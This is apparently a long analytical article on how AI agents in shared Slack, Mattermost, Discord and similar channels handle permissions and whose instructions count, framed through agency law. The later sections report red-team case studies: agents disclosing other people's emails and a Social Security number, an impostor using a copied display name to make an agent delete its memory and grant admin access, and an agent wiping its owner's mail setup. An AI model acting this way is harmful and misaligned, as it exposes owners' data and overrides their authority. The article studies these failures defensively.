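Slack partly addresses this problem by limiting searches based on where they start. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, a search from a public channel returns results only from public channels, even if the person asking has let the agent search private ones. A search from a private channel covers that channel and the public ones. A search from a channel shared with another company covers only that channel. If the salary file were in a separate private channel for managers, a search from the product team's channel would not find it.

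This is more reliable than telling the model to be discreet, because the model can't repeat figures it never received. But Ben has to ask his question somewhere else. The limit also applies only to Slack searches, so the agent may still reach the salary file through a separate connection to a personnel system.

The limit set by the summoner's permissions also stops applying once an answer is posted elsewhere. In one of Slack's examples, an agent searches a user's public, private and direct messages for a past conversation, then posts quarterly business figures in a team channel at the user's request. Slack advises developers to let users confirm before an agent sends messages to channels it has found, so the protection here depends on the user noticing a problem.

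Slack doesn't let workspace guests, such as outside contractors, use these agents. But a guest in Ben's channel can presumably read what the agent posts there, including material from public channels that the guest can't open.

For the rest, Slack relies on guidance. *Agent design* tells developers to make agents "audience-aware" in channels and to send private information only through direct messages, private channels or ephemeral messages, which only the recipient can see. A direct message to Ben would protect the salaries, but a private channel that includes the designers would not. Mattermost takes the simpler approach of showing thread summaries only to the person who asked for them. Being audience-aware depends on the model's discretion, which the Muses-Bench benchmark tests with several users at once.

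Slack also recommends labelling an agent's actions "on behalf of [user]" and marking content that no user has reviewed. These labels would come close to the footer that the person asking on Meta's forum needed. In the salary case, though, a label would only show whose request led to the disclosure.

Mattermost adds a second decision after the tool has run. Ben accepts the salary lookup, sees the result and then chooses between "Share" and "Keep Private". If he keeps it private, his colleagues see neither the figures nor the search terms, and the agent's reply in the channel should leave them out. Mattermost gives the example of a cyber-defence team leader who looks up signs of an attack and keeps the raw data private because it could expose sensitive sources. The leader can later run a narrower request whose result is safe to share. Ben could likewise ask only for a yes or no.

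Search terms can be revealing even before anyone sees a result, as a search for "severance pay, Carla" would alarm people in the channel. Earlier versions of Mattermost showed such details to everyone before the person who summoned the agent had clicked anything. Mattermost now hides them, but colleagues still see the tool's name, so a tool called "salary lookup" would reveal what Ben was checking.

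Mattermost describes the agent's follow-up in two slightly different ways. *Multiplayer Tool Calling* says the agent still has access to the private result when it writes the reply, while the user guide says the reply is generated without the private content. The second approach would be much safer, because the first relies on the model to leave the figures out.

Only Ben can choose to share, and he can't undo it. Mattermost makes accidental disclosure less likely and links deliberate disclosure to a named person, but it doesn't check whether the other readers have permission to open the file. Administrators can also remove Ben's choice by letting a tool run everywhere without approval, which sends its results straight to the channel. Mattermost therefore recommends this setting only for tools whose results are always safe to share.

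### After the summoner has left

Suppose Ana tags the agent and leaves for a holiday before the card appears. Mattermost keeps the card pending and leaves the roadmap unchanged. It never approves the edit automatically after a time limit or passes the card to somebody else. Ben can't accept the edit for her, but he can tag the agent himself, which starts a new request that uses his access rights and needs his approval. This is arguably better for the roadmap, since the dates belong to his team.

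Ana might return to the old card two weeks later and accept its proposal to enter 10 June, although the team has since moved the launch to 17 June. Mattermost gives the agent the thread only up to the message that tagged it, so the agent may have missed the change. Ana's approval would be genuine but based on outdated information. An expiry date on the card would prevent this, as would having the agent reread the thread before making the edit.

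If an automated weekly reminder tags the agent, nobody can approve its tool calls, so Mattermost allows only tools that may run everywhere without approval. A weekly job that corrects the roadmap would need either a person to start it each time or an administrator to declare such edits safe in advance.

Mattermost has since added an option for agents to access outside services with shared credentials instead of the summoner's. The summoner still approves the calls, but everyone who may use the agent gets the same access to those services, whatever their own permissions. The outside service also records the shared account instead of the person who asked. A company may accept these drawbacks for work that should not depend on one employee's login. Avoiding that dependence is also one reason to give an agent its own accounts, as Anthropic does with Claude in channels.

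### What the host can do about a visitor's agent

Ben has little direct say over an agent that answers only to Ana. In Mattermost, a channel administrator can't reject her tool calls, and an objection in the thread may come too late for the agent to read. If Ben writes "please leave the roadmap alone" a minute after Ana tags the agent, the agent doesn't receive his message with that request. Ana can read it and click Reject, so Ben depends on her to do so. Slack has a similar rule for Slackbot, its own agent. Before Slackbot adds anything to a shared document, the person using it must confirm, but the other people who share the document don't have to.

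Ben's best protection is to limit what Ana herself can do. If she can't edit the roadmap, her agent can't either, because it has her access rights. But this also blocks edits by hand that Ben may be happy for her to make, such as correcting a typo.

People in a channel usually need someone else's help to keep the agent out. In Mattermost, the people who manage an agent choose the channels where others may mention it. A channel's managers decide only whether an agent replies there automatically, and turning that off doesn't stop Ana from tagging one.

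In large organisations that use Slack, owners and administrators can restrict AI use in channels they belong to, according to Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists*. The creator of a canvas, which is a shared document, can also restrict AI use of it. Ben could restrict AI use of the roadmap himself if it is a canvas he made, but he would probably have to ask an administrator to restrict AI use in the channel.

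The restriction covers Slackbot, search answers and AI-written canvas content, so it may not stop agents built by other companies. For those agents, Kemple's *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* advises administrators to require approval before anyone installs an app. An administrator approves each agent once for the whole workspace, and may not know that Ben's channel exists. Slack also suggests putting an "AI Excluded" notice in the channel's header, which Ana would see before she tagged an agent.

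## Claude Tag: an agent with accounts of its own

Claude Tag is an agent that the AI company Anthropic released for Slack on 23 June 2026. In channels, it normally uses accounts that Ana's company has set up for it, rather than Ana's access rights, a design called agent identity. Anthropic writes that what it can do "never changes based on who asked". Ben therefore can't defend against it by limiting what Ana herself can do, which was his best defence against her own agent in Slack and Mattermost.

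Each channel has one Claude, which interacts with everyone there and remembers what it learns. Anthropic's product team gets 65% of its code from an internal version of the product, according to *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026).

### From the tag to the posted answer

Suppose an administrator adds Claude to Ben's channel and connects it to the roadmap software. Claude gets a service account there, meaning an account that belongs to a program instead of an employee. Ana then tags Claude and writes "sort out the launch date". As Anthropic describes the process, her request would go like this:

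1. Claude starts a session in a thread under her message.
2. The session runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that thread alone, where Claude can read files and run code.
3. When Claude needs the roadmap, its request leaves the sandbox through Agent Proxy, a checkpoint that blocks any destination the company's settings don't allow.
4. Agent Proxy fetches the key to the roadmap account from a separate store and attaches it to the request.
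5. The roadmap software responds, and Claude posts the result in the thread under its own name.

The language model never receives the key, so a malicious document can't trick it into revealing the key. The document might still trick Claude into misusing the account. An administrator can reduce that risk by making the connection read-only, but can't use settings of this kind to check whether 10 June is the right date.

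None of these steps checks whether Ana may edit the roadmap. If Claude's account in Ben's channel can edit it, Ana can have Claude change the date even though her account only lets her read the page. If Claude's account can only read the page, Claude can't edit it for Ben, even though his team sets the dates.

Ben does gain some control over a task that Ana has started, because anyone in the channel can steer a session by replying in its thread. In an example from Anthropic, Jordan asks Claude what is still open before a launch, then Sam asks it to include some vendor quotes, and Claude adds them even though Sam didn't tag it. Ben could likewise reply "leave the roadmap alone, I'll settle the date tomorrow", or press a Stop button, after which Claude posts a line naming him. But Sam only added to Jordan's request. If Ana answers Ben with "no, go ahead", the rule that anyone can steer doesn't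 help Claude choose between them.

When Claude posts in a different channel, it adds a line such as "Sent by Claude in #team-eng on behalf of @jordan", with a link to the original thread. This would help the saleswoman see where the launch announcement came from. However, the line names whoever last addressed Claude in the thread. If Ana asks for the announcement and Ben then asks Claude which date it plans to use, the post could carry Ben's name, and readers could reasonably think he had approved it.

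Claude's memory raises a similar problem. Claude keeps notes for each channel, and anyone in the channel can correct or remove them. Past practice is legitimate evidence of implied authority, but if Ana tells Claude to remember that marketing may set launch dates, her claim could later look like the team's policy, so Claude would need to record who made it.

### Why Anthropic gave Claude its own accounts

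In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, the engineer Noah Zweben gives two reasons why an agent in a shared channel should not act as the user, one being that agents increasingly work when nobody is present. Zweben writes that the length of tasks agents can reliably complete alone has doubled roughly every four months, and that they now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. A weekly job that corrects the roadmap can use a service account even after Ana has left the company.

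The other reason is that several people may direct one task. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones to use. This reason is persuasive for joint work, but less so for Ana's errand, which only one person requested.

Anthropic also argued in June that if Claude uses no employee's credentials, a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents". That guarantee would have protected the designers' salaries in Ben's channel. With agent identity, an administrator can limit Claude to what the channel's least privileged member may see, so every colleague who reads an answer could also have opened its source. But Claude then can't help Ben with his budget there.

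That protection depends on how strictly administrators limit access, but Anthropic's post also advises giving Claude generous access, because it becomes more useful with each system it can reach. The post accepts that a member who can't open a code repository may be able to have Claude read it to them. Zweben calls this "unusual" but considers it a necessary step for agents that work in teams.

A company might well want Claude to answer members' questions about code they can't open themselves. Someone in customer support may need to know whether a bug has been fixed without needing access to the code. But whoever closed the repository to them may have had a reason, and the administrator who connected it to the channel may never have compared the channel's members with the people allowed to read the repository. The company has allowed Claude to read the code and the member to ask questions,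 but that doesn't quite establish that it meant the member to have the code.

In June, Anthropic said it planned an option under which Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the asker's permissions allowed it. In its current documentation, Anthropic still describes Claude summarising a document for someone whose account can't open it.

### Channel membership as access control

The security company Tenable examined this design within a week of the release and published its analysis, *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), on 15 July. It concludes that companies must now treat a Slack channel's settings as part of their access control. Adding a colleague to Ben's channel used to let them read and write messages. With Claude there, it also lets them use whatever the administrator has connected. Tenable stresses that the newcomer gains no permissions of their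 own and that Claude's access stays the same. But for someone who wants to know what is in a closed repository, asking Claude may be nearly as good as opening it.

Whoever invites that colleague is probably thinking about the conversation rather than the repository. Public channels are riskier still, since any employee can usually join them without an invitation. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". Anthropic writes that, by default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can address it, though companies can restrict Claude to people with a suitable role.

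Another of Tenable's findings weakens the claim that Claude uses no personal credentials. Claude works through its own app on GitHub, but for services such as Google Drive it reuses the login of the administrator who connected them. This is harmless if the administrator created a separate account for Claude. If they used their own account, people in the channel may be able to reach the administrator's files through Claude, which is the kind of indirect access that Anthropic had ruled out.

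Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic replied the same day with an explanation of the access model, and on 2 July it said it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to the product team. These replies suggest that Anthropic considered the behaviour intentional. Tenable sees an advantage in the design, because a senior employee can't use Claude to make changes beyond the limits set for the channel. It recommends reviewing a channel's members and connections together, letting only named people invite others to sensitive channels, and using individual employees' permissions where the work allows it.

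Ben can also tell Claude what his team wants before anyone summons it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag settings map*, members of the company's Claude organisation can edit the standing instructions for a channel they are in, unless an administrator prevents it. Ben could write, "Only the product team sets launch dates. Ask Ben before changing the roadmap." This would make the host's wishes clear, but it would not lock the page, and Ana could edit the instruction too.

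### The return of the summoner's permissions

Personal connectors link an employee's own Claude account to services such as their email and calendar. In July Anthropic said that they never applied in channels. By September a limited number of organisations could use them there, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*. They are now on for every company on the Team plan. Administrators can still manage individual services, but they have no setting to turn off personal connectors in channels for the whole organisation.

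Suppose Ana asks Claude in the channel to find a free half-hour in her calendar. Claude shows her a private prompt with three choices. "Allow" lets it use her connectors and post most results directly. "Allow with review" makes it show her every result first. "Don't allow" refuses the request. If she chooses review, Claude reads her calendar with her permissions, shows her the free slot and posts it once she approves. She can save "Allow" or "Allow with review" for future tasks in every channel, and Claude then starts those tasks without asking.

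Even under plain "Allow", Claude checks each result for sensitive material, such as pay, health information and unannounced plans, and holds anything suspicious for review. If Ben's connectors can reach his salary file, the check should catch the designers' individual salaries. It might miss their combined cost, from which either designer could subtract their own salary to find the other's.

Anthropic describes the check as "a screen, not a guarantee", and says it doesn't consider whether other people in the channel have the same access. So it could pass the routine-looking minutes of a managers' meeting, even if the managers had agreed to keep them to themselves. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can require people to review every result from their connectors.

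Agency law suggests what such a review should include. Under § 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's consent excuses an agent's breach of duty only if the agent has disclosed the facts it knows would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. For Ben, an important fact is who will read the answer. He knows this in a channel of five people but may not in one of 200. If the software could detect that some people in the channel can't open the file, telling Ben so would be more informative than a general warning about sensitive content.

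Personal connectors undo part of the June argument. Ben's credentials are now used in a shared channel, and his private files can reach it if he allows the task and the check misses something, or if he approves a result without reading it carefully. A narrower protection remains, which is that nobody else can use his connectors, because a colleague's request in the same thread runs with the channel's access.

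Anthropic also designed Claude to take direction only from Ben while it works on his connector task. Claude should treat other people's messages as information, not instructions, which is how Anthropic's constitution for its models handles people who are not principals. This depends more on the model's behaviour than on a technical restriction. By the time a designer replies "show us the breakdown", Claude has already read the file, so its own judgement and the review have to keep the figures out of the thread.

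The two original reasons explain where the company's accounts are still used. Scheduled jobs and work that Claude starts by itself never use personal connectors, because nobody may be there to give permission. When one person makes a request, Anthropic's workable answer is to apply that person's permissions, which is close to Mattermost's approach.

The change gives the host less control. Once Ana's task uses her connectors, only she can see its Stop button, and Ben's "leave the roadmap alone" no longer counts as an instruction that Claude must follow. But his message is still strong evidence about whether Ana may change the date, and after reading it, Claude can hardly have a reasonable belief that it may edit his team's page.

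### Several principals and a borrowed winchman

Many people can direct Claude, which raises the question of whose agent it is. Under section 3.14 of the Restatement, one agent may act for several principals in the same matter. They may be coprincipals under § 3.16, like two owners of a house who appoint one estate agent. The agent may also be a subagent, whom another agent appoints to do part of its own work.

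Jordan and Sam both gave Claude instructions, but their company appointed Claude and let them use it. That makes them less like coprincipals than like the "persons designated by the principal" whose instructions an agent must also follow. Although Anthropic's June post describes the agent's identity as belonging to the channel, the channel can't be a principal either. It is only a place in Slack, and its settings record what an administrator decided for the company.

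This matters when Ana and Ben disagree. Claude's principal is their employer, which presumably wants the people responsible for launch dates to set them, so Claude should give Ben's view more weight on the date, even if Ana summoned it. If Ana and Ben were coprincipals, each would have a separate claim to Claude's loyalty.

Section 8.06 still offers a useful rule for such disagreements. An agent that acts for several principals in a transaction between them must deal fairly with each, disclose that it acts for the others, and tell each one the facts that would affect their judgement. Claude could similarly tell Ben that Ana asked for the edit and tell Ana that Ben's team hasn't settled the date.

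Courts have also had to decide whom a worker serves when one employer lends them to another. In *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an accident on a ship. Standard Oil had hired a stevedore, a contractor who loads ships, to fill it with cases of oil. A winchman employed by Standard Oil operated the steam winch that lifted the cases from the dock, and the stevedore paid the company for the hoisting. The stevedore's men did the rest of the work. The winchman couldn't tell from his position when to raise or lower a load, so one of the stevedore's men signalled to him with a whistle. The winchman lowered a load before the signal and injured Anderson, one of the stevedore's workers in the hold.

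Standard Oil argued that the winchman had been working for the stevedore at that moment. The Court asked "whose is the work being performed", and thought the answer usually depended on who had the power to control the worker. It distinguished that power from "mere suggestion as to details or the necessary cooperation", and counted the whistle as cooperation. Standard Oil had hired and paid the winchman, could dismiss him, owned the winch, and had chosen to do the hoisting itself for a fee, so the Court held it responsible for his mistake.

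The U.S. Supreme Court compared this to hiring a carriage with a driver, where the passenger may suggest the route without becoming the driver's employer. It contrasted this with *Murray v. Currie* (1870), an English case in which a shipowner supplied a winch and sailors to a stevedore who had full control over the unloading. A sailor operated the winch carelessly, but the shipowner was not liable because the sailor was doing the stevedore's work.

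These cases are about who pays for an injury, not about what a worker had permission to do. But the Court's test, which looks at whose work it is and who controls it, is a good guide to the different ways Ana can use Claude:

| Where Ana asks | Whose access Claude uses | Who can direct the task | Likely principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the channel | The company's, as set for that channel | Anyone there who may use Claude | The company |
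| In the channel, with her connectors | Ana's, plus the channel's | Ana | Ana, acting for the company |
| In a one-to-one message | Ana's | Ana | Ana, acting for the company |

In an ordinary channel request, Ana is like the passenger in the carriage. She says what she wants done, but the company chose Claude and can end the arrangement. Anthropic bills the company for the work and describes Claude in channels as acting "under your organization's identity". The Court treated payment as useful evidence but gave more weight to control, and here both suggest that Claude acts for the company. Ana can therefore ask for anything, but she has only the authority the company has given her, which may not include setting launch dates.

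When Claude uses Ana's connectors, she is more like the stevedore in *Murray*. She gives the instructions, can stop the work, and is named in the record. But she is still an employee, so subagency may describe the arrangement best. Under § 3.15, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If Ben lets Claude use his connectors and it posts the salaries, the company would reasonably expect Ben to explain.

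An agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent. On the Team plan, personal connectors are on by default, so having them on is little evidence that the company wants to grant this authority.

One task can also combine the two kinds of access. Claude might find a date in Ana's email through her connector, then enter it on the roadmap through the company's account. Her permission covers the search, but the edit needs permission from the company or from Ben's team. The roadmap's history would show only that Claude made the change.

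### Group messages and channels shared with outsiders

Claude originally didn't work in group messages, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*. It now does, but it uses the company's accounts and the connections set for the whole workspace, which can easily surprise people. If Ana messages Claude alone, it uses her account, but if she starts a private conversation with Claude and Ben, it works for the company unless she lets it use her connectors for her own request. Administrators can't give a single group message its own settings, and it has no host to set rules.

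By default, Claude doesn't respond in channels that include workspace guests, such as contractors. An administrator can instead choose a setting called "Channel only", which removes the tools, instructions and memory that Claude would otherwise take from the wider workspace. Even on the most open setting, Anthropic doesn't let Claude search the workspace while a guest is in the channel, because the results could include messages the guest can't see.

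Slack Connect channels, which two or more companies share, have changed the most. In July Anthropic excluded Claude from them "regardless of configuration". An administrator can now let it answer there, with the same reduced access as under "Channel only". Suppose Ben shares his channel with a design agency, and Farid, who works there, tags Claude. Claude will answer Farid and can normally use any tools or repositories that an administrator attached directly to the channel, including those attached before the agency joined. Farid can also have Claude change the channel's notes. Anthropic advises administrators to check all of this before they share a channel, since Tenable's point about membership now applies to people at another company.

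Farid can ask Claude to do things, but on the *Standard Oil* test he is not its principal. Ben's company still controls the accounts, the limits and the off switch, and the agency's staff can't use the commands that mute or restart Claude. The company should therefore expect to answer for what Claude does at Farid's request. If an administrator has attached a tool for charting sign-ups, Farid is probably allowed to ask Claude for a chart. That permission doesn't extend to moving the launch date, and if he says Ben has agreed to a new one, Claude should check with Ben.

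Apparent authority also matters more here than among colleagues. If Claude tells Farid that the launch is on 10 June, the agency may book staff for that week. Ben's company put Claude in the channel and let outsiders ask it questions, so Farid has some reason to think he can rely on the answer. A pinned note from Ben that reads "Claude can't confirm launch dates, please ask me" would make that belief much harder to defend.

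## Agents of Chaos: owners and strangers on the same chat server

If Farid tells Claude that Ben has agreed to a new launch date, Claude has to judge whether Farid speaks for Ben. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing how agents handle requests and claims from people they don't work for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five further attempts that the agents largely resisted.

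### Six agents and their owners

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same software as MJ Rathbun. Each had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and edit files. Each also had an email account and a place on a server in Discord, a chat service with channels much like Slack's. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced both.

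Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. The researchers invented an owner called Danny for Jarvis. In agency terms, an owner was both principal and deployer. Everyone else was a participant, and became a summoner by messaging the agent.

This is a simpler arrangement than Claude Tag, where a company lets everyone in a channel give the agent work. Ash worked for Chris alone, so other people's requests counted only as far as Chris had allowed. Chris had put Ash on a server with his colleagues, and the researchers had told the agents to introduce themselves to the lab by email. This showed that Ash was allowed to talk to these people, and arguably to do them small favours, but not that it was allowed to give them the contents of its mailbox.

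### What the agents did for people who weren't their owners

Natalie, the study's lead author, asked the agents Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files, among other things, and they did most of what she asked. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents generally complied with anyone's request if it didn't look harmful, even if it had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner.

Not all of this was misconduct, since someone who asks a colleague's assistant to look something up is not usually doing anything wrong, and the assistant can often assume that the colleague wouldn't mind. But owners pay for an agent's computing, and a small request can turn into a long task. At a researcher's request, Ash and Flux began answering each other's messages and kept going for at least nine days.

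The email cases are much harder to excuse. Ash gave a researcher called Aditya the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with Aditya, and then the full text of nine emails between other people. Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted Danny's bank account and Social Security numbers. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Jarvis had apparently reacted to the words "Social Security number" without considering whether Danny had allowed this person to read his mail.

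In another case, Natalie emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on Discord that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting a single email and eventually wiped its whole local mail setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand. Deleting the setup didn't protect the secret, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

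Ash asked for confirmation twice before wiping the mail setup, but both times it asked Natalie. She could decide what happened to her secret, but the mail setup was Chris's, so her confirmation was no better than Ana's thumbs-up on a date that belonged to Ben's team. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have suggested that Natalie change the password, which would have protected her without harming Chris.

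A participant can also have a real grievance. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without asking them, and one of them, Alex, objected. Alex could fairly demand that Ash remove their name, and Ash offered to do so. Under further pressure, Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, although it refused to delete its main memory file altogether. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that it could stay, and Ash immediately agreed. Ash had wronged Alex and owed them a remedy, but that didn't give Alex authority over where Ash worked. Ash could have asked Chris before agreeing to leave.

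### OpenClaw's rule for group chats

OpenClaw gives each new agent a file of standing instructions, *AGENTS.md*, which its owner can change. Its rule for group chats is that having access to the owner's things doesn't mean sharing them, and that in groups the agent is "a participant, not their voice or their proxy". This wording dates from July 2026, so the agents in the study may have had a different version.

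The second half of the rule limits the agent's authority to speak for its owner. Ash may tell the group that its email is broken, but not that Chris will fix it by Friday. The agents' main failure, though, was using their owners' files, mail and computing time for whoever asked, which the first half of the rule addresses. Ash and Jarvis did something like letting everyone in a group chat into a friend's house because they had the keys.

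The file also requires agents to ask before they send emails, post publicly or run destructive commands, but it doesn't specify whom to ask. In a private chat there is only one person to ask, but in a group an agent could follow the instruction as written by getting Natalie's permission to wipe Chris's mail setup. It would be better to instruct agents to ask their owner.

It is also hard for an agent to avoid speaking as its owner when it uses the owner's account. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the agent has no separate user on WhatsApp and replies from the owner's account, so readers will naturally think the owner wrote the message. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, proposes telling the agent to treat outgoing messages "as if the owner is personally signing it". This is compatible with OpenClaw's rule that the agent is not its owner's voice, because the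 rule is about what the owner has permitted and the proposed instruction is about what readers will believe. An agent that writes from its owner's account needs both, and should probably say very little in a group without asking.

OpenClaw's developers would object that the study used their software in a way they don't support. Their *Security trust model* limits each installation to one owner or a team whose members trust each other. It warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools "shares that agent's delegated tool authority". On this view, Chris let Natalie use Ash's tools by letting her message Ash.

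That fairly describes what the software enforces, but it overstates what Chris permitted. Someone who lets colleagues talk to his assistant hasn't agreed to let them delete his email. The objection also does little to undermine the study, because OpenClaw supports group chats on Discord, Slack, WhatsApp and several other services. Owners can easily end up sharing a group with people they trust in conversation but wouldn't trust with their email.

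### When the agent judges who speaks for its principal

On the Discord server, the agent had to decide whether a human was its owner or spoke for its owner, whereas in the earlier cases people such as the saleswoman had to decide whether an agent spoke for its principal.

The rule of apparent authority is still useful when the roles are reversed, because it depends on something the principal has said or done. Aditya's claim to have Chris's permission can't be enough for Ash, since Chris had no part in making it. For the same reason, Jake couldn't make himself an employee of the petrol station by buying the uniform. If a claim were enough, anyone could get Chris's emails by saying that Chris had agreed, and Chris couldn't prevent it.

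Such a claim is still evidence, since most people tell the truth about what their colleagues want. It gives the agent a good reason to ask its principal.

Evidence that comes from the owner can justify more, depending on what it shows:

| What Ash sees | Who controls it | What Ash can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Aditya writes "Chris said I could" | Aditya | Ask Chris |
| A message from someone with the display name "Chris" | The sender | Check which account sent it |
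| A message from the account that Chris registered as his own | Chris, unless someone has stolen the account | Treat the message as coming from Chris |
| Chris adds Aditya to the server | Chris | Talk to Aditya |
| Chris writes "Show Aditya the survey emails" | Chris | Show Aditya those emails, but not the rest |
| Chris has watched Ash give Aditya similar lists and has not objected | Chris | Give Aditya another list of the same kind |

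Ash can normally follow an instruction once it verifies that the message comes from Chris, its principal, but verifying that a message comes from Aditya does not establish what Chris has allowed Aditya to do.

### Displayed names and verified accounts

One researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the name changes. Ash noticed that the ID was not Chris's and refused again.

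The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. From there, Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, personality and tool settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks, Natalie used the same method to have Ash email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

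Ash had access to the same evidence about the account in both channels. The sudden change of name in the original channel probably prompted Ash to check it, but nothing did so in the new one. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it can check the ID in any channel. In agency terms, Chris would be telling Ash in advance which account's instructions to treat as his, and an impostor who copied his display name couldn't change that.

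Storing the ID in the agent's standing instructions also makes it available in every session without mixing people's conversations. OpenClaw recommends separate sessions when several people send an agent direct messages, so that one person's conversation doesn't leak into another's. But separate sessions also stop the agent from carrying a warning about an impostor from one conversation to the next.

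Programmers have made the same mistake in ordinary code, with no language model involved. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts thirteen security advisories about OpenClaw checking a changeable name, instead of a fixed ID, against a list of permitted people on Discord, Telegram, iMessage and other services. In one case, OpenClaw's own tests had treated admission by username as correct. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, lists a similar fault in OpenClaw's connection to Slack, which the developers fixed in version 2026.5.3.

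OpenClaw's defaults now make it harder for a complete stranger to reach an agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on most chat services the agent doesn't process direct messages from unknown people, who get a pairing code instead. Groups are closed to people who aren't on a list. These defaults would be less effective against the researchers in the study, who were the owners' colleagues and would probably have been on the list.

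The software could also tell the model who is speaking. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code from April 2026 and found that the software checks whether a sender is the owner and uses the result to block certain tools, but doesn't pass it on to the model. Ash evidently did see user IDs on Discord, so what reaches the model may depend on the version or the chat service. A line added by the software, such as "This message is from your owner", would be more reliable than leaving the model to infer who is speaking from names and tone.

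### Approval at second hand

A speaker can use their own name and still falsely claim that someone else has approved a request. *GreyZone* (2026) tested this with Clawith, a system in which a company's agents can message one another. An ordinary member of a group wanted information from a protected memo, and a private agent called Meeseeks could supply it. The group's agent, Morty, accepted a claim that someone had approved the request, although the records contain no check with that person. Morty then asked Meeseeks for the information without mentioning that permission had been disputed, and posted what it received in the group.

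This made the false claim harder to catch. Morty had seen the dispute and could have asked the supposed approver, but Meeseeks received only a request from another agent. If Morty had written "A group member says this is approved, but I haven't confirmed it", Meeseeks would have had a reason to refuse or check.

Written rules can create the same problem. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, the research group that ran the agents, describes Ash as managing its own Discord server, so enforcing rules there was plausibly part of its job. But the rules had to come from Chris or someone he had chosen, and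 neither Ash's agreement to the document nor its official-sounding name could give the researcher that authority.

### What the agents refused

The agents also turned down many requests. A researcher tried to get one of them to spread malicious instructions to other agents, using encoded text, images and fake system commands. The agent refused every version and once replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". This reply almost exactly matches the legal rule, since whoever types a message controls its formatting and can add such tags.

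Other refusals had less to do with authority. One agent declined to forge the sender's address on an email because it considered this unethical and often illegal, and it would presumably have refused its owner too. Jarvis disclosed Danny's bank details but refused to alter the stored emails directly when the same researcher claimed that the account number was wrong. The agents seem to have been better at recognising a suspicious request than at noticing when an ordinary one, such as listing emails, came from the wrong person.

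Doug did consider whom it worked for when Aditya asked it to arrange a meeting with Andy. It became suspicious and refused, but gave away Andy's private email address in the process.

A researcher called Gabriele emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both refused to believe him. When he offered other ways to prove who he was, Doug answered that accepting them would mean "letting you define what counts as proof".

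The agents then messaged Andy's Discord account to ask whether it was still Andy, and treated the reply as conclusive. Shapira and colleagues call this circular, because a thief using the account would also have said yes. The reply did prove very little, but the agents still had better reason to trust the account Andy had been using all along than an email from an address with no known connection to Andy. They needed a second way to reach Andy, such as a phone number or a trusted colleague Andy had named in advance. Without one, an owner who had lost the account would have had trouble regaining control of the agents.

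When Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later discussed the request on Discord, where Doug warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to be more careful and asked Andy how strict to be with such requests. Asking Andy was better than either agent's original decision, because it was up to Andy to decide what Natalie was allowed to ask for.

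### What the study can show

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to measure how often they occur. One example is enough to show that an agent can hand a mailbox to the wrong person or accept a false name. The examples are more realistic than most laboratory tests because the agents had working email accounts, kept memories between conversations and dealt with many people over several days.

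The study can't show how common such failures are. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so their requests were not typical of colleagues. They also didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the published case doesn't show how many attempts that took. Some details may change, since Bau Lab's *Suggestions* collects proposed corrections from people who have checked the paper against the chat logs.

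The cases don't provide a fair comparison of the two models. Ash, which used Kimi, was involved in many of the worst failures, but it also had a different owner from Doug and Mira and faced different attacks. Doug and Mira had the same model and the same owner, yet they responded differently to the same request from Natalie, so a single refusal or failure is weak evidence of what an agent would do next time.

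Measuring rates requires many controlled tests, as in the Muses-Bench benchmark of agents with several users. Siu and colleagues used 135 pairs of scenarios to test whether models act on information about authority. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. In some pairs, a document contained a request to send a client's contact list to someone, and the only difference was whether the software had verified the document's author as a colleague. They tested ten models, including Kimi K2.6, the successor to the model Ash used.

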